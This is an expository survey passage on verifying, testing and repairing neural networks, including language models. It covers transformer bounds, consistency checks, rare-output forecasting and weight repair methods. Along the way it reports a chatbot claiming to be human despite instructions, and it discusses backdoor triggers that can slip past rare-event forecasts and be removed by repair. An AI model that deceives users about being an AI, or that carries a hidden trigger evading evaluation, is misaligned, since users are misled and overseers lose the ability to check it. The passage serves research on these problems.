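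Better training and better verifiers also help. The training searches each box for the point that the classifier gets most wrong and adjusts the weights to correct it. After this training, α,β-CROWN verified 88% of the medical boxes. For robot questions, the verifier Marabou had the best result on boxes fitted to word changes, verifying 45% of them. Test accuracy fell by only about one percentage point in both cases.

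The table counts rewordings that fall in any box, including boxes without a proof. If the rewordings are spread evenly among the boxes, only about a fifth of the robot questions and a quarter of the medical queries fall in a box with a proof, even after this training. Some of the test rewordings also came from the programs that shaped the boxes, so real users' questions may fall outside the boxes more often.

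A box can also contain sentences that should get a different label. In one of Casadio and colleagues' examples, a user says they like chatting to humans and asks whether the chatbot is one. Vicuna rephrases this as a question about whether the chatbot enjoys conversation, which is a different question. If a proved box contains both embeddings, the proof guarantees that the classifier mislabels the second question. The problem, as with the handwritten digits, is the choice of region rather than the validity of the proof.

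For a filter, this error may be acceptable, because an unnecessary disclosure does little harm. Missing a real question is worse, and training on the boxes reduced such misses in ordinary testing. On reworded robot questions, a normally trained classifier caught 72% of those it should have, while one trained on the boxes caught 95%. Training on the boxes also led to more false alarms, and the share of flagged questions that were really about the chatbot's identity fell from 95% to 81%.

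### Bounds for transformers

To prove something about a language model itself, a verifier has to propagate bounds through a transformer. Several projects do this with zonotopes. A zonotope is the set of points formed by adding fixed vectors to a centre, with each vector multiplied by its own factor between −1 and 1. When two quantities depend on the same factor, the zonotope preserves the relationship between them.

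In the example network, x1 = 4 + 4a and x2 = b, where a and b are the factors. The inputs to the two neurons are 4 + 4a + 6b and 4 + 4a − 6b. Their sum is 8 + 8a, which lies between 0 and 16. With separate intervals, each input is only known to lie between −6 and 14, so the sum could be anything from −12 to 28.

*Language Models That Walk the Talk* (2025) uses zonotopes to check language models against synonym substitutions. A zonotope containing the embeddings of the possible substitutes passes through the model's own layers, so the proof is no longer limited to a small classifier at the end. *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) similarly applies the verifier CORA to language models.

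Attention, the operation that combines information from different positions, causes a problem that ReLU networks don't have. It multiplies pairs of numbers that both depend on the input, and the graph of a product is a saddle-shaped surface that a flat bound fits badly. Suppose x and y both lie between −1 and 1. Two planes lie on or above the surface xy:

xy ≤ 1 + x − y and xy ≤ 1 − x + y.

At x = 1 and y = −1, the product is −1, but the first plane gives 3 and the second gives −1. At the opposite corner, where x = −1 and y = 1, the first gives −1 and the second gives 3. A verifier that keeps only one plane therefore has a poor bound in part of the region, and the errors grow from layer to layer until they cause false alarms. Keeping both planes for every product would make the number of combinations grow exponentially.

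*Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement* (2026) addresses this by writing the tighter bound with a ReLU. The lower of two values p and q equals p − ReLU(p − q), which the verifier can already relax. Huang, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Parameterized Abstract Interpretation for Transformer Verification*, average the bounds instead. Any weighted average of two valid upper planes is also valid, and the verifier can adjust the weight much as α-CROWN adjusts its slopes. Weighting the two planes above equally gives xy ≤ 1 everywhere. Huang and colleagues proved many robustness properties that earlier methods could not, and their advantage on interval bounds grew with network depth.

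The transformers that verifiers can handle are still small. The two vision transformers in the 2026 competition have between 68,000 and 76,000 parameters and two or three layers. Their proposers replaced layer normalisation, which rescales values differently for every input, with a simpler operation that is fixed after training. Both networks classify only about 60% of CIFAR-10 photographs correctly. α,β-CROWN proved 123 of the 200 properties, which let each colour value change by one brightness step.

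GPT-2's smallest version has 124 million parameters, over 1,600 times as many as either of these. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) tries to certify that the model's choice of next token stays the same when the input embeddings change slightly. Bounding all 50,257 output scores closely would take too much computation, so the method uses a zonotope for the leading scores and, for the rest, a cruder limit based on how fast scores can change. With changes of up to 0.002, it certified 20 of 50 inputs.

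These certificates are not proofs, because the cruder limit is an estimate multiplied by a safety factor. With a smaller factor, some certificates were wrong. With a factor of 2, no errors appeared in 450 checks on GPT-2 and a smaller model, but the checks used only 150 different inputs. By the 3/n rule for samples with no errors, up to 2% of inputs could still have a wrong certificate. The neighbourhoods are also tiny, and since tokens are discrete, each may contain only the original token's embedding.

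Hai Duong, Thanh Le and ThanhVu Nguyen, who work on the verifier NeuralSAT, are trying to verify larger models with *ZonoGPT: Towards an Abstract Domain for Verifying Large GPT Models* (2026). An abstract domain is the family of shapes, such as boxes or zonotopes, that a verifier uses to enclose possible values. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* reports that, as of October 2026, formal methods apply only to small networks, though recent progress suggests that individual properties of models with billions of parameters will become provable.

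### Checks that need no correct answer

Most consistency checks for large language models are tests on samples of related questions. Their advantage over ordinary tests is that no one needs to know the right answers, because if a model gives contradictory answers to two questions, at least one is wrong.

*Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr, 2023) proposed consistency checks as a way to test models that may be better than any human judge, and applied them to three tasks. A chess engine gave opposite evaluations of positions that were equivalent under the rules. GPT-4 forecast sports records that rose and fell over time, although a record can only improve. A model acting as a judge refused bail to a defendant but granted it after the researchers added a felony to the defendant's criminal record. Much stronger models have since replaced GPT-4, so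 these cases are more useful as illustrations of the method than as evidence about current systems.

The method suits forecasting especially well because the true answer may not be known for years, but probabilities must obey fixed rules that can be checked now. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka et al., 2024) turns these rules into tests. F(P) is the probability that a model gives to the statement P. The failures in the last column are invented.

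| Check | Requirement | A failure |
|---|---|---|
| Negation | F(P) + F(not P) = 1 | 60% that a bill passes, 50% that it doesn't |
| Paraphrase | F(P) = F(Q) if P and Q mean the same | 60% that Ann beats Bob, 70% that Bob loses to Ann |
| Consequence | F(P) ≤ F(Q) if P implies Q | 30% that a team wins the league, 25% that it finishes in the top three |
| And/or | F(P) + F(Q) = F(P or Q) + F(P and Q) | 50% and 40% for two events, 60% for at least one, 20% for both |

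Paraphrase consistency is the language-model equivalent of requiring the same decision throughout a region of inputs, whereas the other three checks require answers to differ in a particular way. All four are relational properties. Paleka and colleagues also test rules for conditional probabilities, such as the chance of one event if another happens.

Forecasts are rarely consistent to the last decimal, so the size of a violation matters. A natural measure is the profit someone could guarantee by betting against the forecaster. Suppose the forecaster treats its probabilities as fair prices for tickets that pay $1 if an event happens. In the first failure in the table, it would pay 60 cents for a ticket on the bill passing and 50 cents for a ticket on the bill failing. Exactly one ticket pays out, so the seller makes 10 cents whatever happens. If the probabilities added up to 101%, the profit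 would be one cent.

A forecaster can also be consistent but useless, since answering 50% to every question would pass all four checks in the table. A failed check is more informative than a passed one, provided the questions are related as claimed. "Will she win the election?" and "Will she be president next year?" look like paraphrases, but the winner might die before taking office. When a language model writes or screens the question pairs, some apparent inconsistencies will be errors in the pairing like this one.

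The way testers choose the rewordings also affects the result. *How Perturbations Propagate* (2026) compares random token replacements with replacements chosen by HotFlip, which uses the model's gradients to find damaging ones. With 5% of the tokens replaced, GPT-2 Large's average prediction error on the text (the negative log-likelihood) was 4.38 for random replacements and 5.03 for chosen ones. With 30% replaced, the errors were 8.35 and 10.68. Testing with random changes therefore underestimates the damage a deliberate search can do, and the gap was larger at the higher replacement rate. GPT-2 is an old and small model, so the effect may differ in size in current models.

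### When the same prompt gets different answers

Chatbots usually pick each token at random, in proportion to the model's probabilities, so the same prompt can produce different answers even though the network's calculation hasn't changed. Casadio and colleagues show Vicuna answering one prompt in two different ways. They had told it to reply with a fixed disclosure whenever it was asked about its identity, but in at least five cases it claimed to be human.

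If a language model's output is random, a property of the model has to be about probabilities. For example, "the answer is yes for every rewording" becomes "the probability of yes is at least 99% for every rewording". Answers can then vary because the input changes or because the output is random, and a careless test can confuse the two.

Suppose a model answers "yes" to one wording of a question 80% of the time and to another wording 60% of the time. If a tester asks each wording once, the answers disagree with a probability of 0.8 × 0.4 + 0.2 × 0.6 = 44%. This is not strong evidence that wording matters, because answers also disagree when the wording stays the same. Two answers to the first wording disagree 32% of the time and two answers to the second disagree 48% of the time, an average of 40%.

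The wording adds only 4 percentage points. If the two probabilities are p and q, it adds (p − q)², which is small unless the difference is large, so comparing single answers is an insensitive test. Asking the question 100 times in each wording and estimating p and q separately is better, and would reveal a difference of 20 points fairly reliably.

Always choosing the most likely token removes the randomness of sampling, but rounding can still change which of two almost equally likely tokens is chosen. One different token early in an answer then changes the input for every later step. A model can also assign nearly the same answer probabilities for two wordings of a question and still produce opposite answers, just as close inputs can fall on opposite sides of a decision boundary.

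For a single prompt, a program can compute guaranteed bounds on the probability that a language model's randomly sampled output obeys a rule. *Veriphi* (2026) describes one such program, BEAVER, which systematically explores the possible outputs. It handles prefix-closed rules, meaning that if a text obeys the rule, so does every beginning of that text. An example is "The answer never contains an e-mail address." Once a partial answer breaks such a rule, every continuation breaks it too, so BEAVER can discard all of them.

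For example, the search might find complete answers that obey the rule, with a combined probability of 70%, and partial answers that already break it, with a combined probability of 20%. The remaining 10% is unexplored, so the probability of obeying the rule is between 70% and 80%. More searching narrows this range. The range accounts for the randomness in answers to that prompt, but it may not hold if the prompt is reworded.

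### Failures too rare to appear in a test

Even a tiny probability of failure matters for a model that many people use. If one request in a billion leads to a dangerous answer, a service with a billion requests a day has a 63% chance of at least one such answer each day. A test with a million random requests would almost certainly find none.

*Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) studies a simplified version of this problem. Inputs come from a known distribution, the model always chooses its most likely next token, and the task is to estimate how often it chooses one particular rare token. Wu and Hilton worked with small transformers, for which the true frequency can be found by drawing a very large number of samples.

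One approach, importance sampling, is to oversample inputs that cause the rare output and then correct for the oversampling. Suppose each prompt consists of two words drawn at random from a list of 1,000, and only one ordered pair triggers the output. Its probability is one in a million. If a tester instead draws each trigger word half of the time, the pair comes up in about a quarter of the trials. Each hit is weighted by the pair's true probability divided by its new one, which is 0.000001/0.25 = 0.000004, and each miss counts as zero. The average over all trials is then about one in a million, and a few hundred trials are enough for a good estimate.

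The estimate depends on the search finding the triggers. If the search concentrates on the wrong words, the estimate will usually be zero. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) reports that this often happens for the rarest outputs. The correction also requires the exact probability of every input sequence, which no one knows for requests from real users.

The other approach does not require finding a trigger. It runs ordinary inputs, records the values inside the network and extrapolates from them. For example, suppose the rare token's score is on average 10 below the score it needs, with a standard deviation of 2. If the scores follow a bell curve, the token reaches the needed score with a probability of about 3 in 10 million. If the standard deviation is really 2.2, the probability is nearly ten times as high, so a small error in the middle of the distribution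 leads to a large error in the tail.

A more refined version splits each set of internal values into two parts and recombines parts from different inputs, so 1,000 inputs give a million combinations. This assumes that the two parts vary independently. The method removes the correlation between them, but uncorrelated quantities can still depend on each other, as *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* points out. The method mostly overestimates the probability of rare events.

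The table gives average errors on eight kinds of input text, including English, Spanish and computer code, for two of Wu and Hilton's models.

| Method | First model | Second model |
|---|---|---|
| The same guess for every token | 6.47 | 6.87 |
| Extrapolation with a bell curve | 5.77 | 6.12 |
| Extrapolation with recombined parts | 3.82 | 4.94 |
| Importance sampling, each token chosen separately | 2.22 | 3.23 |
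| Importance sampling, by a random walk through inputs | 3.29 | 3.16 |

Importance sampling did best on average, but neither of its two forms, a random walk and choosing tokens separately, was reliably better than the other. On the first model, the random walk had the lower error on hexadecimal text (2.20 against 3.72) but the higher error on text in capitals (6.56 against 3.22). An engineer with a new kind of input would therefore not know in advance which method to trust. The 2026 work also proposes a new way to score estimates, because an underestimate can hide a real danger, while an overestimate wastes effort on a false alarm. One of the methods it describes is a form of multilevel splitting.

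In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) use a sample of realistic requests to forecast what will happen with many more. For each request, they estimate an elicitation probability, the chance that a random answer to it shows the unwanted behaviour. This chance can be far too small for the behaviour to appear in a test. But for a particular ten-token text, they can calculate it directly by multiplying the model's probabilities for the ten tokens. If each is 10%, the chance is one in ten billion.

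The forecast relies on the highest of these probabilities, which tends to rise in a regular way as the number of requests grows. As a simplified example, suppose the highest value is one in a million among 100 requests, one in 100,000 among 1,000 requests and one in 10,000 among 10,000 requests. If the trend continues, at least one of ten million requests will have about a 10% chance of producing the unwanted answer. Jones and colleagues found that this method could predict behaviours such as help with dangerous chemical synthesis for up to 1,000 times as many requests as they had tested.

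The extrapolation assumes that later requests come from the same distribution as the tested ones and that the trend has no break. The first assumption may fail because users share prompts that work, and someone trying to obtain a dangerous answer doesn't choose requests at random. The second may fail because a model might contain a hidden trigger phrase that changes its behaviour completely. If no tested request is close to that phrase, the highest observed probabilities can follow a smooth trend without revealing it, as with the narrow strip in the altered example network.

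## Repairing a network from sampled violations and from whole regions

When a test or a verifier finds a violation, engineers usually want to change the network to remove it. Retraining from the start with the faulty inputs added is slow, and the original training data may be private or lost. Many engineers therefore fine-tune the network, training it a little longer on a small set of inputs that includes the violations. Like testing, fine-tuning works on individual inputs, so a correction that holds at every chosen point can fail between them.

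### Correcting a point or a box

Suppose the example network should give a positive decision everywhere in its box, and random sampling finds a violation at (6, 0), where f is −0.2. The simplest correction is to raise the output bias, the constant 1 in the formula, to 1.2. The output at (6, 0) is then 0, which counts as positive, so no known violations remain. But the decision is still negative wherever x1 is above 6, which is a quarter of the box. At (8, 0), for example, the output has only risen from −0.6 to −0.4.

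Because f is linear on each region, its lowest value in the box is at one of the regions' seven corners. The output is 1 at (0, 0), 0.4 at (0, 1) and (0, −1), −0.2 at (6, 1) and (6, −1), and −0.6 at (8, 1) and (8, −1). The smallest increase in the bias that corrects the whole box is therefore 0.6.

The new bias also affects inputs outside the box. At (0, 2), for example, the output rises from −0.2 to 0.4 and the decision becomes positive. The decision also becomes positive for every other input whose output was negative but no lower than −0.6. If those negative decisions were right, the repair has introduced new errors.

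Another way to repair the box is to shrink both output weights from −0.1 to −0.0625. The total change is then 0.075, compared with 0.6 for the other repair. The two repaired networks still make the same decision on every input, inside or outside the box, because the output of one is always 1.6 times the output of the other. Many repair methods minimize the change to the weights, but the size of that change can be a poor guide to how many decisions will change.

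### Searching and correcting in turn

In counterexample-guided repair, one program searches for an input that violates the property. A second program then changes the weights so that this input and all the earlier ones satisfy the property, while keeping the network as accurate, or as close to the original, as it can. The two steps repeat until a verifier proves that no violation is left.

If the loop can change only the output bias of the example network, the searches might return violations at (6, 0), (7, 0) and (8, 0) in turn. The loop would set the bias to 1.2, then 1.4, then 1.6, and a fourth search would prove the property. If the first search returned the worst violation, (8, 0), one correction would be enough.

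In *A Robust Optimisation Perspective on Counterexample-Guided Repair of Neural Networks*, Boetius, Leue and Sutter (2023) prove that this loop always ends for linear models if the region is a box or another bounded shape with flat sides and every search returns the worst violation. The worst violation of a linear model is always at a corner of the region. The loop keeps every earlier counterexample, so a corrected corner stays correct, and the loop must end because there are finitely many corners. A similar argument works for a single ReLU neuron on a box, because increasing one input while the others stay fixed either never lowers the neuron's output or never raises it.

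The argument fails for a whole network, where the worst violation can lie anywhere in the region and can move whenever the weights change. If the region is unbounded, the loop can run forever. Boetius and colleagues give an example with one adjustable number θ and two outputs, ReLU(−θ) and ReLU(θ − x). The outputs must add up to at least 1 for every real number x, and the correction step tries to keep the first output small. If θ starts at 0, the search can return x = 0, where both outputs are 0. The correction raises θ to 1, the next search returns x = 1, the correction raises θ to 2, and so on. Setting θ to −1 would satisfy the property for every x, but each correction moves θ further from −1.

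Most properties used in practice, including those for ACAS Xu, concern bounded regions, and Boetius and colleagues left open whether the repair loop always ends for these. On a computer, the loop must end if every correction succeeds, because there are finitely many inputs and it never returns the same one twice. But an ACAS Xu network has so many possible inputs that this guarantee is of little practical use.

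Repair can loop forever, even on a simple linear model, if the search returns arbitrary violations instead of the worst ones. Suppose the model θ − x must output at least 0 for every x between 0 and 1. The smallest θ that works is 1. If the search returns x = 1/6, then 1/4, then 3/10, and continues towards 1/2 without reaching it, the smallest correction each time sets θ to the latest x, so θ never reaches 1/2.

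### Quick violations or the worst ones

Most verifiers stop at the first violation they find, so this result could have been a problem for repair in practice. Boetius and colleagues tested it on 34 ACAS Xu networks that violate property 2, which concerns distant, slow intruders. Those violations turned out to be acceptable, so the repairs test the method rather than fix a safety problem. They also repaired a digit classifier 50 times, each time for a different group of 25 images whose classification had to stay the same under small changes to every pixel.

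The experiments used the verifier ERAN in two ways, either stopping at the first violation or continuing until it found the worst one. Using the worst violations usually took fewer rounds, but stopping early was usually faster overall because the searches were shorter. Although some repairs failed, the experiments showed no practical disadvantage from stopping early.

A falsifier made the digit repairs faster still. Boetius and colleagues searched for violations with projected gradient descent in the first rounds and used the verifier only once that search found no more. The gradient search was about ten times as fast as the early-stopping verifier, and it sometimes found worse violations. But the verifier often found violations that the gradient search had missed, and the loop then needed several more rounds, so relying on the falsifier alone would often have ended the repair too soon.

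For linear models, the proof about corners leads to a method that needs no loop. Boetius and colleagues applied it to models that predict where a number is stored in a sorted list, with a permitted error of 100 places. Each model has one input, so a requirement holds across a range if it holds at both ends. The method puts all these requirements into one optimisation problem. It repaired 72% of the models, compared with 58% and 30% for two methods that use the loop. Apart from a small safety margin, it finds a repair whenever one exists, so no weights would have met the requirements for the other 28%.

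### Two effects of one weight

*Provable Repair of Deep Neural Networks* (Sotoudeh and Thakur, 2021) extends corner checking to whole networks. The main difficulty is that changing a weight in a hidden layer usually moves the linear regions and their corners.

Their example is a small network with one input x. For x between 0 and 2, it computes

N(x) = −ReLU(x) + ReLU(x − 1).

The output falls from 0 to −1 as x goes from 0 to 1, then stays at −1. Doubling the weight on x in the second ReLU changes it from ReLU(x − 1) to ReLU(2x − 1). This changes the slope of the last piece from 0 to 1, but it also moves the start of that piece from x = 1 to x = 0.5. At x = 0.75, raising the weight from 1 has no effect until the weight reaches 4/3, where the ReLU switches on and the output begins to rise. In a deep network, changing a single weight can cause many such switches, so linear programming cannot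 find the right change directly.

A decoupled network keeps two copies of the weights so that a repair can change the output without changing which ReLUs are on. The first copy is used only to determine which ReLUs are on. The second copy computes the output using those on-off states, even where its own values would have given different ones. The copies start out identical, so the decoupled network initially gives the same outputs as the original. The repair then changes one layer of the second copy. Because the first copy is unchanged, the linear regions stay where they were, and the output at any fixed input is an affine function of the changes to that layer's weights.

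Suppose N(0.5) has to lie between −1 and −0.8, and N(1.5) between −0.2 and 0. The original values are −0.5 and −1. Let a be the change to the weight in the first ReLU, b the change to the weight in the second, and c the change to the second ReLU's bias. Then

N(0.5) = −0.5 − 0.5a

N(1.5) = −1 − 1.5a + 1.5b + c.

The first requirement makes a at least 0.6. With a = 0.6, the second makes 1.5b + c at least 1.7. Each unit of b adds 1.5 to that sum and each unit of c adds 1, so the best choice is b = 1.7/1.5, or about 1.13, with c left at 0. The total change of about 1.73 is the smallest possible. A linear programming solver does the same calculation for thousands of weights and inputs. If no change to the chosen layer of the decoupled network would work, the solver can prove that too.

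This kind of point repair also works for networks with smooth activation functions such as tanh. For each input, the second copy of the network replaces these functions with tangent lines.

However, the repair introduces a defect, a jump in the network's output at x = 1. The output is close to −1.6 just below x = 1 and about −0.47 just above it, because the second ReLU still switches on at x = 1 but no longer starts from zero. A decoupled repair can therefore satisfy its own property while giving very different outputs for two almost identical inputs.

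### From a region to its corners

With the linear regions fixed, repairing a whole region reduces to repairing finitely many points. Suppose the output of the same small network has to lie between −0.8 and −0.4 for every x from 0.5 to 1.5. These inputs cover parts of two linear pieces, which meet at x = 1. It is enough to enforce the bounds at the ends of these parts, x = 0.5, 1 and 1.5. The bounds must be enforced twice at x = 1, once for each piece, because the repaired network may jump there.

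Changing the weight in the first ReLU by −0.2 gives outputs of −0.4, −0.8 and −0.7 at the three points, so the whole range satisfies the property. A repair based only on the two ends of the range could stop at a change of about −0.13. Both ends would pass, but x = 1 would still fail, with an output of about −0.87.

In two dimensions, the points to repair are the corners of the polygons on an exact map. These corners give the exact requirement for the decoupled network, whereas ProF, the fairness repair described earlier, covers its regions with bounds that may be loose.

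In 2019 Sotoudeh and Thakur removed the odd zones from the ACAS Xu maps with an earlier version of this idea. They also kept two copies of the weights, but changed only one weight at a time. For a given weight, each corner has an interval of changes that would give it the right advisory. For each weight in a layer, the program found the change that lay in the most intervals. It then made the best of these changes and started again.

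Changing five weights removed most of the unwanted zones. The share of corners with the right advisory rose from 99.6% to 99.994% in the repair of the misplaced strong turns, and from 99.6% to 99.98% in the repair of the band behind the ownship. Both repairs also slightly improved a second map, with faster aircraft, that the program had not used. A third repair made the boundary between "strong left" and "strong right" more symmetric, but it created a small "strong right" zone within a "weak left" area of the second map. This program satisfied as many corners as it could but did not guarantee all of them, whereas the linear program of 2021 either satisfies them all or proves that no change to the layer it repairs can do so.

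### What the repairs changed elsewhere

Sotoudeh and Thakur compared provable repair with fine-tuning on three tasks. The first was property 8 for ACAS Xu, which allows either of two advisories. They repaired the network on ten randomly chosen two-dimensional slices that contained violations. A linear program can't express "one advisory or the other", so at each corner they required whichever of the two already had the better score.

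The second task used handwritten digits, and each region was the line from a clear image to a foggy version of it, covering every density of fog in between. The third was a point repair of SqueezeNet, an image classifier, using 752 photographs, most of which it had misclassified. The table shows the gain in accuracy on similar faulty inputs that the repair had not used, and the loss in accuracy on inputs whose outputs should not have changed.

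| Task | Method | Gain on similar inputs, in points | Loss on other inputs, in points | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu, 10 slices | provable repair | 94.7 | 0 | 21 seconds |
| | fine-tuning | 96.0 | 11.9 | stopped after 78 minutes |
| Foggy digits, 100 lines | provable repair, layer 2 | 42.9 | 2.4 | 11 minutes |
| | provable repair, layer 3 | 46.0 | 5.9 | 18 seconds |
| | fine-tuning, higher learning rate | 37.7 | 31.4 | 3 seconds |
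| | fine-tuning, lower learning rate | 60.0 | 3.2 | 2 seconds |
| Photographs, 752 images | provable repair, best layer | not measured | 5.3 | 8 minutes |
| | fine-tuning, batches of 2 | not measured | 15.4 | 82 minutes |
| | fine-tuning, batches of 16 | not measured | 13.4 | 153 minutes |

On ACAS Xu, provable repair used more than 150,000 corners, and fine-tuning used the same number of random points from the ten slices. Only three of those random points were violations before fine-tuning, but 181 were afterward. Fine-tuning also broke 650 of 5,466 other inputs that the network had handled correctly. Provable repair fixed all ten slices completely and broke none of the 5,466.

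The guarantee covers only the repaired slices, though. Sotoudeh and Thakur collected another 5,466 violations from 12 other slices, and 290 of them remained after the repair. Property 8 therefore still fails on the five-dimensional region for which Katz and colleagues wrote it.

A more cautious form of fine-tuning also did well on this task. It changes a single layer, penalises large changes and stops when accuracy on some held-back points begins to fall. Applied to either of the last two layers, it corrected all 5,466 violations from the other slices in under three seconds, with a loss of less than 1%. But it left between 10 and 50 of its own sampled points wrong. Judging by average results alone, an engineer might well prefer it to provable repair, though provable repair has a guarantee on the chosen slices.

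On foggy digits, too, fine-tuning and provable repair are closer than the guarantees suggest. With the lower learning rate, fine-tuning raised accuracy on new foggy images from 19.5% to 79.5%, while the better of the two provable repairs reached 65.5%. But the higher learning rate lowered accuracy on clear digits by 31 points, and in a run with 50 lines it left the network about 11% accurate, close to guessing. Provable repair avoids the choice of learning rate but still requires choosing which layer to repair.

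For the photographs, Sotoudeh and Thakur tried ten layers and reported the one with the smallest loss. Seven of the ten could be repaired for all 752 images, two provably could not, and one ran out of time. They used the same set of about 500 images to pick the best layer and to measure its loss, so the 5.3 points are probably slightly too favourable. The cautious form of fine-tuning lost almost nothing here, but it classified at most 28% of the faulty photographs correctly.

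### Patching one linear region

Region repair with decoupled networks needs a list of linear regions and their corners, which Sotoudeh and Thakur can compute only for lines and flat slices. It can also change decisions far from the fault. Fu and Li (2021) address both problems with REASSURE, which leaves the original weights unchanged and adds a small network for each faulty linear region (*Sound and Complete Neural Network Repair with Minimality and Locality Guarantees*).

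The altered example network, with its faulty strip near x1 = 3.5, is a good candidate for a local repair. The output in the strip falls as low as −0.95. Raising the output bias by 0.95 would fix the strip but also make every decision in the box positive. A local patch can raise the output in the strip without moving the decision boundary at x1 = 5.

Each patch starts with an affine correction p, which a linear program chooses so that the largest change to the output within the faulty region is as small as possible. Another part of the patch, g, equals 1 inside the region and falls to 0 a short distance outside it. If K is an upper limit on the size of p, the patch adds

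ReLU(p + K g − K) − ReLU(−p + K g − K)

to the network's output. Where g is 1, this equals ReLU(p) − ReLU(−p), which is just p. Where g is 0, neither ReLU has a positive input, so the patch adds nothing.

The correction has to fade out over a short distance because a ReLU network's output is a continuous function of its input. Fu and Li prove that if the correction fades quickly enough, the patch has no effect on linear regions that don't touch the faulty one, and it never makes a correct neighbouring region incorrect. Engineers can therefore add patches one after another without undoing earlier repairs. In principle, a loop of searching and patching should also terminate, since the original network has finitely many linear regions, but the number of patches could be enormous.

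Fu and Li compared REASSURE with decoupled repair on a HorizontalCAS network, a simpler relative of ACAS Xu with three inputs. The property required "strong right" when the intruder is near and approaching from the left, and the network violated it in 87 linear regions. Both methods corrected all 87. Accuracy fell from 97.9% to 97.8% with REASSURE and to 85.6% with decoupled repair. REASSURE took about 2.5 seconds. Decoupled repair took about 26, most of it spent listing the regions' corners. REASSURE, like ProF, uses linear programming duality instead.

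Each patch added 66 parameters on average, so 87 patches add about 5,700 to a network that began with about 3,000, whereas decoupling only doubles the original number of parameters.

A repair that affects only one region can't correct the same kind of fault in other regions. Fu and Li repaired a network on 100 misclassified images from a test set of handwritten digits, and accuracy on that set rose from 98.0% to 99.0%. The set has 10,000 images, so those 100 account for the whole gain. Decoupled repair lowered accuracy to 96.1% in the same test, but its wider effects made it useful on new images in the fog experiments. A local repair is therefore a better choice when the fault is isolated than when it is one example of a general weakness.

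### Changing only the weights

Decoupled networks and patches change the network's structure, so the software that runs it may have to change too. Architecture-preserving repair, which Tao and colleagues introduced in 2023 with a tool called APRNN, changes only the weights and biases.

A repair over a whole region can use the region's corners without listing the linear regions inside it. If each ReLU has the same state at every corner, it keeps that state throughout the region. The network is then affine there, so checking the corners is enough to prove the property for the whole region, in any number of dimensions. If a ReLU's state differs between corners, changing the biases can make it the same at all of them.

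In the example network, adding 6 to the bias of each hidden neuron keeps both neurons on throughout the box. The output becomes −0.2 − 0.2 x1, which falls to −1.8 at x1 = 8. Raising the output bias by 1.8 then makes the decision positive everywhere in the box, and evaluating the four corners proves it. The repair also removes the bend in the decision boundary from the box, which may be a serious drawback if the network needs to make finer distinctions there.

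The number of corners limits this approach. A box over the five inputs of ACAS Xu has 32 corners, but one over the 784 pixels of a handwritten digit has about 10^236. Lines, triangles and other shapes with few corners remain manageable even when each point has thousands of coordinates.

### Repair without a proof

For larger networks, many methods give up the guarantee. *Shapley-Guided Neural Repair Approach via Derivative-Free Optimization* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes one called SHARPEN. It first estimates how much each layer and neuron contributes to the faulty outputs. It then adjusts the neurons with the highest estimates using an evolutionary search, which tries many sets of changes, keeps the better ones and uses them to choose the next. The search needs no gradients, so it does not depend on a particular kind of neuron.

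SHARPEN can reduce several kinds of fault, including hidden triggers planted during training, sensitivity to small changes in the input, and unequal treatment of groups. On a score that combines how well a method repairs the fault with how much accuracy the network keeps, it beat the best earlier methods by up to 10.56% on triggers and 11.82% on unfairness. Accuracy typically fell by less than two percentage points.

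Sun and colleagues define a successful repair much more weakly than the provable methods do. They count a repair as successful if the measured failure rate is below a chosen threshold and accuracy has not fallen too far. For triggers, the failure rate is the share of test inputs containing the trigger that still produce the attacker's chosen answer. Because the rate is measured only on test inputs, even a rate of zero would not prove that the repair works for every input.

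### Why repair is harder than verification

A verifier has to decide whether a property holds for every input with the weights fixed, whereas a repair program has to decide whether any choice of weights would make that true. *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* (Wurm, 2026) studies how much harder this makes the problem when at most k weights and biases can change.

If the new values must come from a finite grid, the repair problem belongs to the complexity class Σ₂ᵖ, one level above NP. A program could guess the new values, but checking the guess would require solving a verification problem. Even with an instant verifier, finding the right values would still be an NP problem.

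If the new values can be any real numbers, Wurm places the problem in a different class, defined by polynomial equations and inequalities over the real numbers. Polynomials appear because weights in successive layers multiply each other. If both weights in w2 × (w1 × x) can change, for example, the expression contains a product of two unknowns, and deeper networks produce longer products. These results are upper limits on the difficulty of repair. Wurm conjectures, but does not prove, that repair is as hard as any problem in the two classes.

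Decoupled repair avoids this difficulty by changing only one layer and keeping the on-off states fixed, so no two unknown weights multiply each other. Its running time grows polynomially with the number of corners, but that number can be very large.

### Rounding the repaired weights

Wurm points out that repair tools usually search over real numbers and then round the result, so the problem they solve is not the one the answer is used for. Rounding matters especially for the smallest possible repair, which usually meets at least one requirement with no margin.

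For example, the point repair of Sotoudeh and Thakur's small network changed two weights by 0.6 and 1.1333…, which put N(1.5) exactly at its lower limit of −0.2. Rounding the second change to 1.13 lowers N(1.5) to −0.205, so the repair fails.

If both outputs must clear their limits by a margin of 0.01, the two changes become 0.62 and 1.16, and small rounding errors no longer matter. Boetius and colleagues require a margin of this size in their method for linear models to guard against floating-point errors. A larger margin tolerates coarser rounding but forces a larger change to the network, and sometimes no repair with that margin exists. For a whole region, the engineer can run a verifier again after rounding the network's weights, so that the proof applies to the deployed weights.
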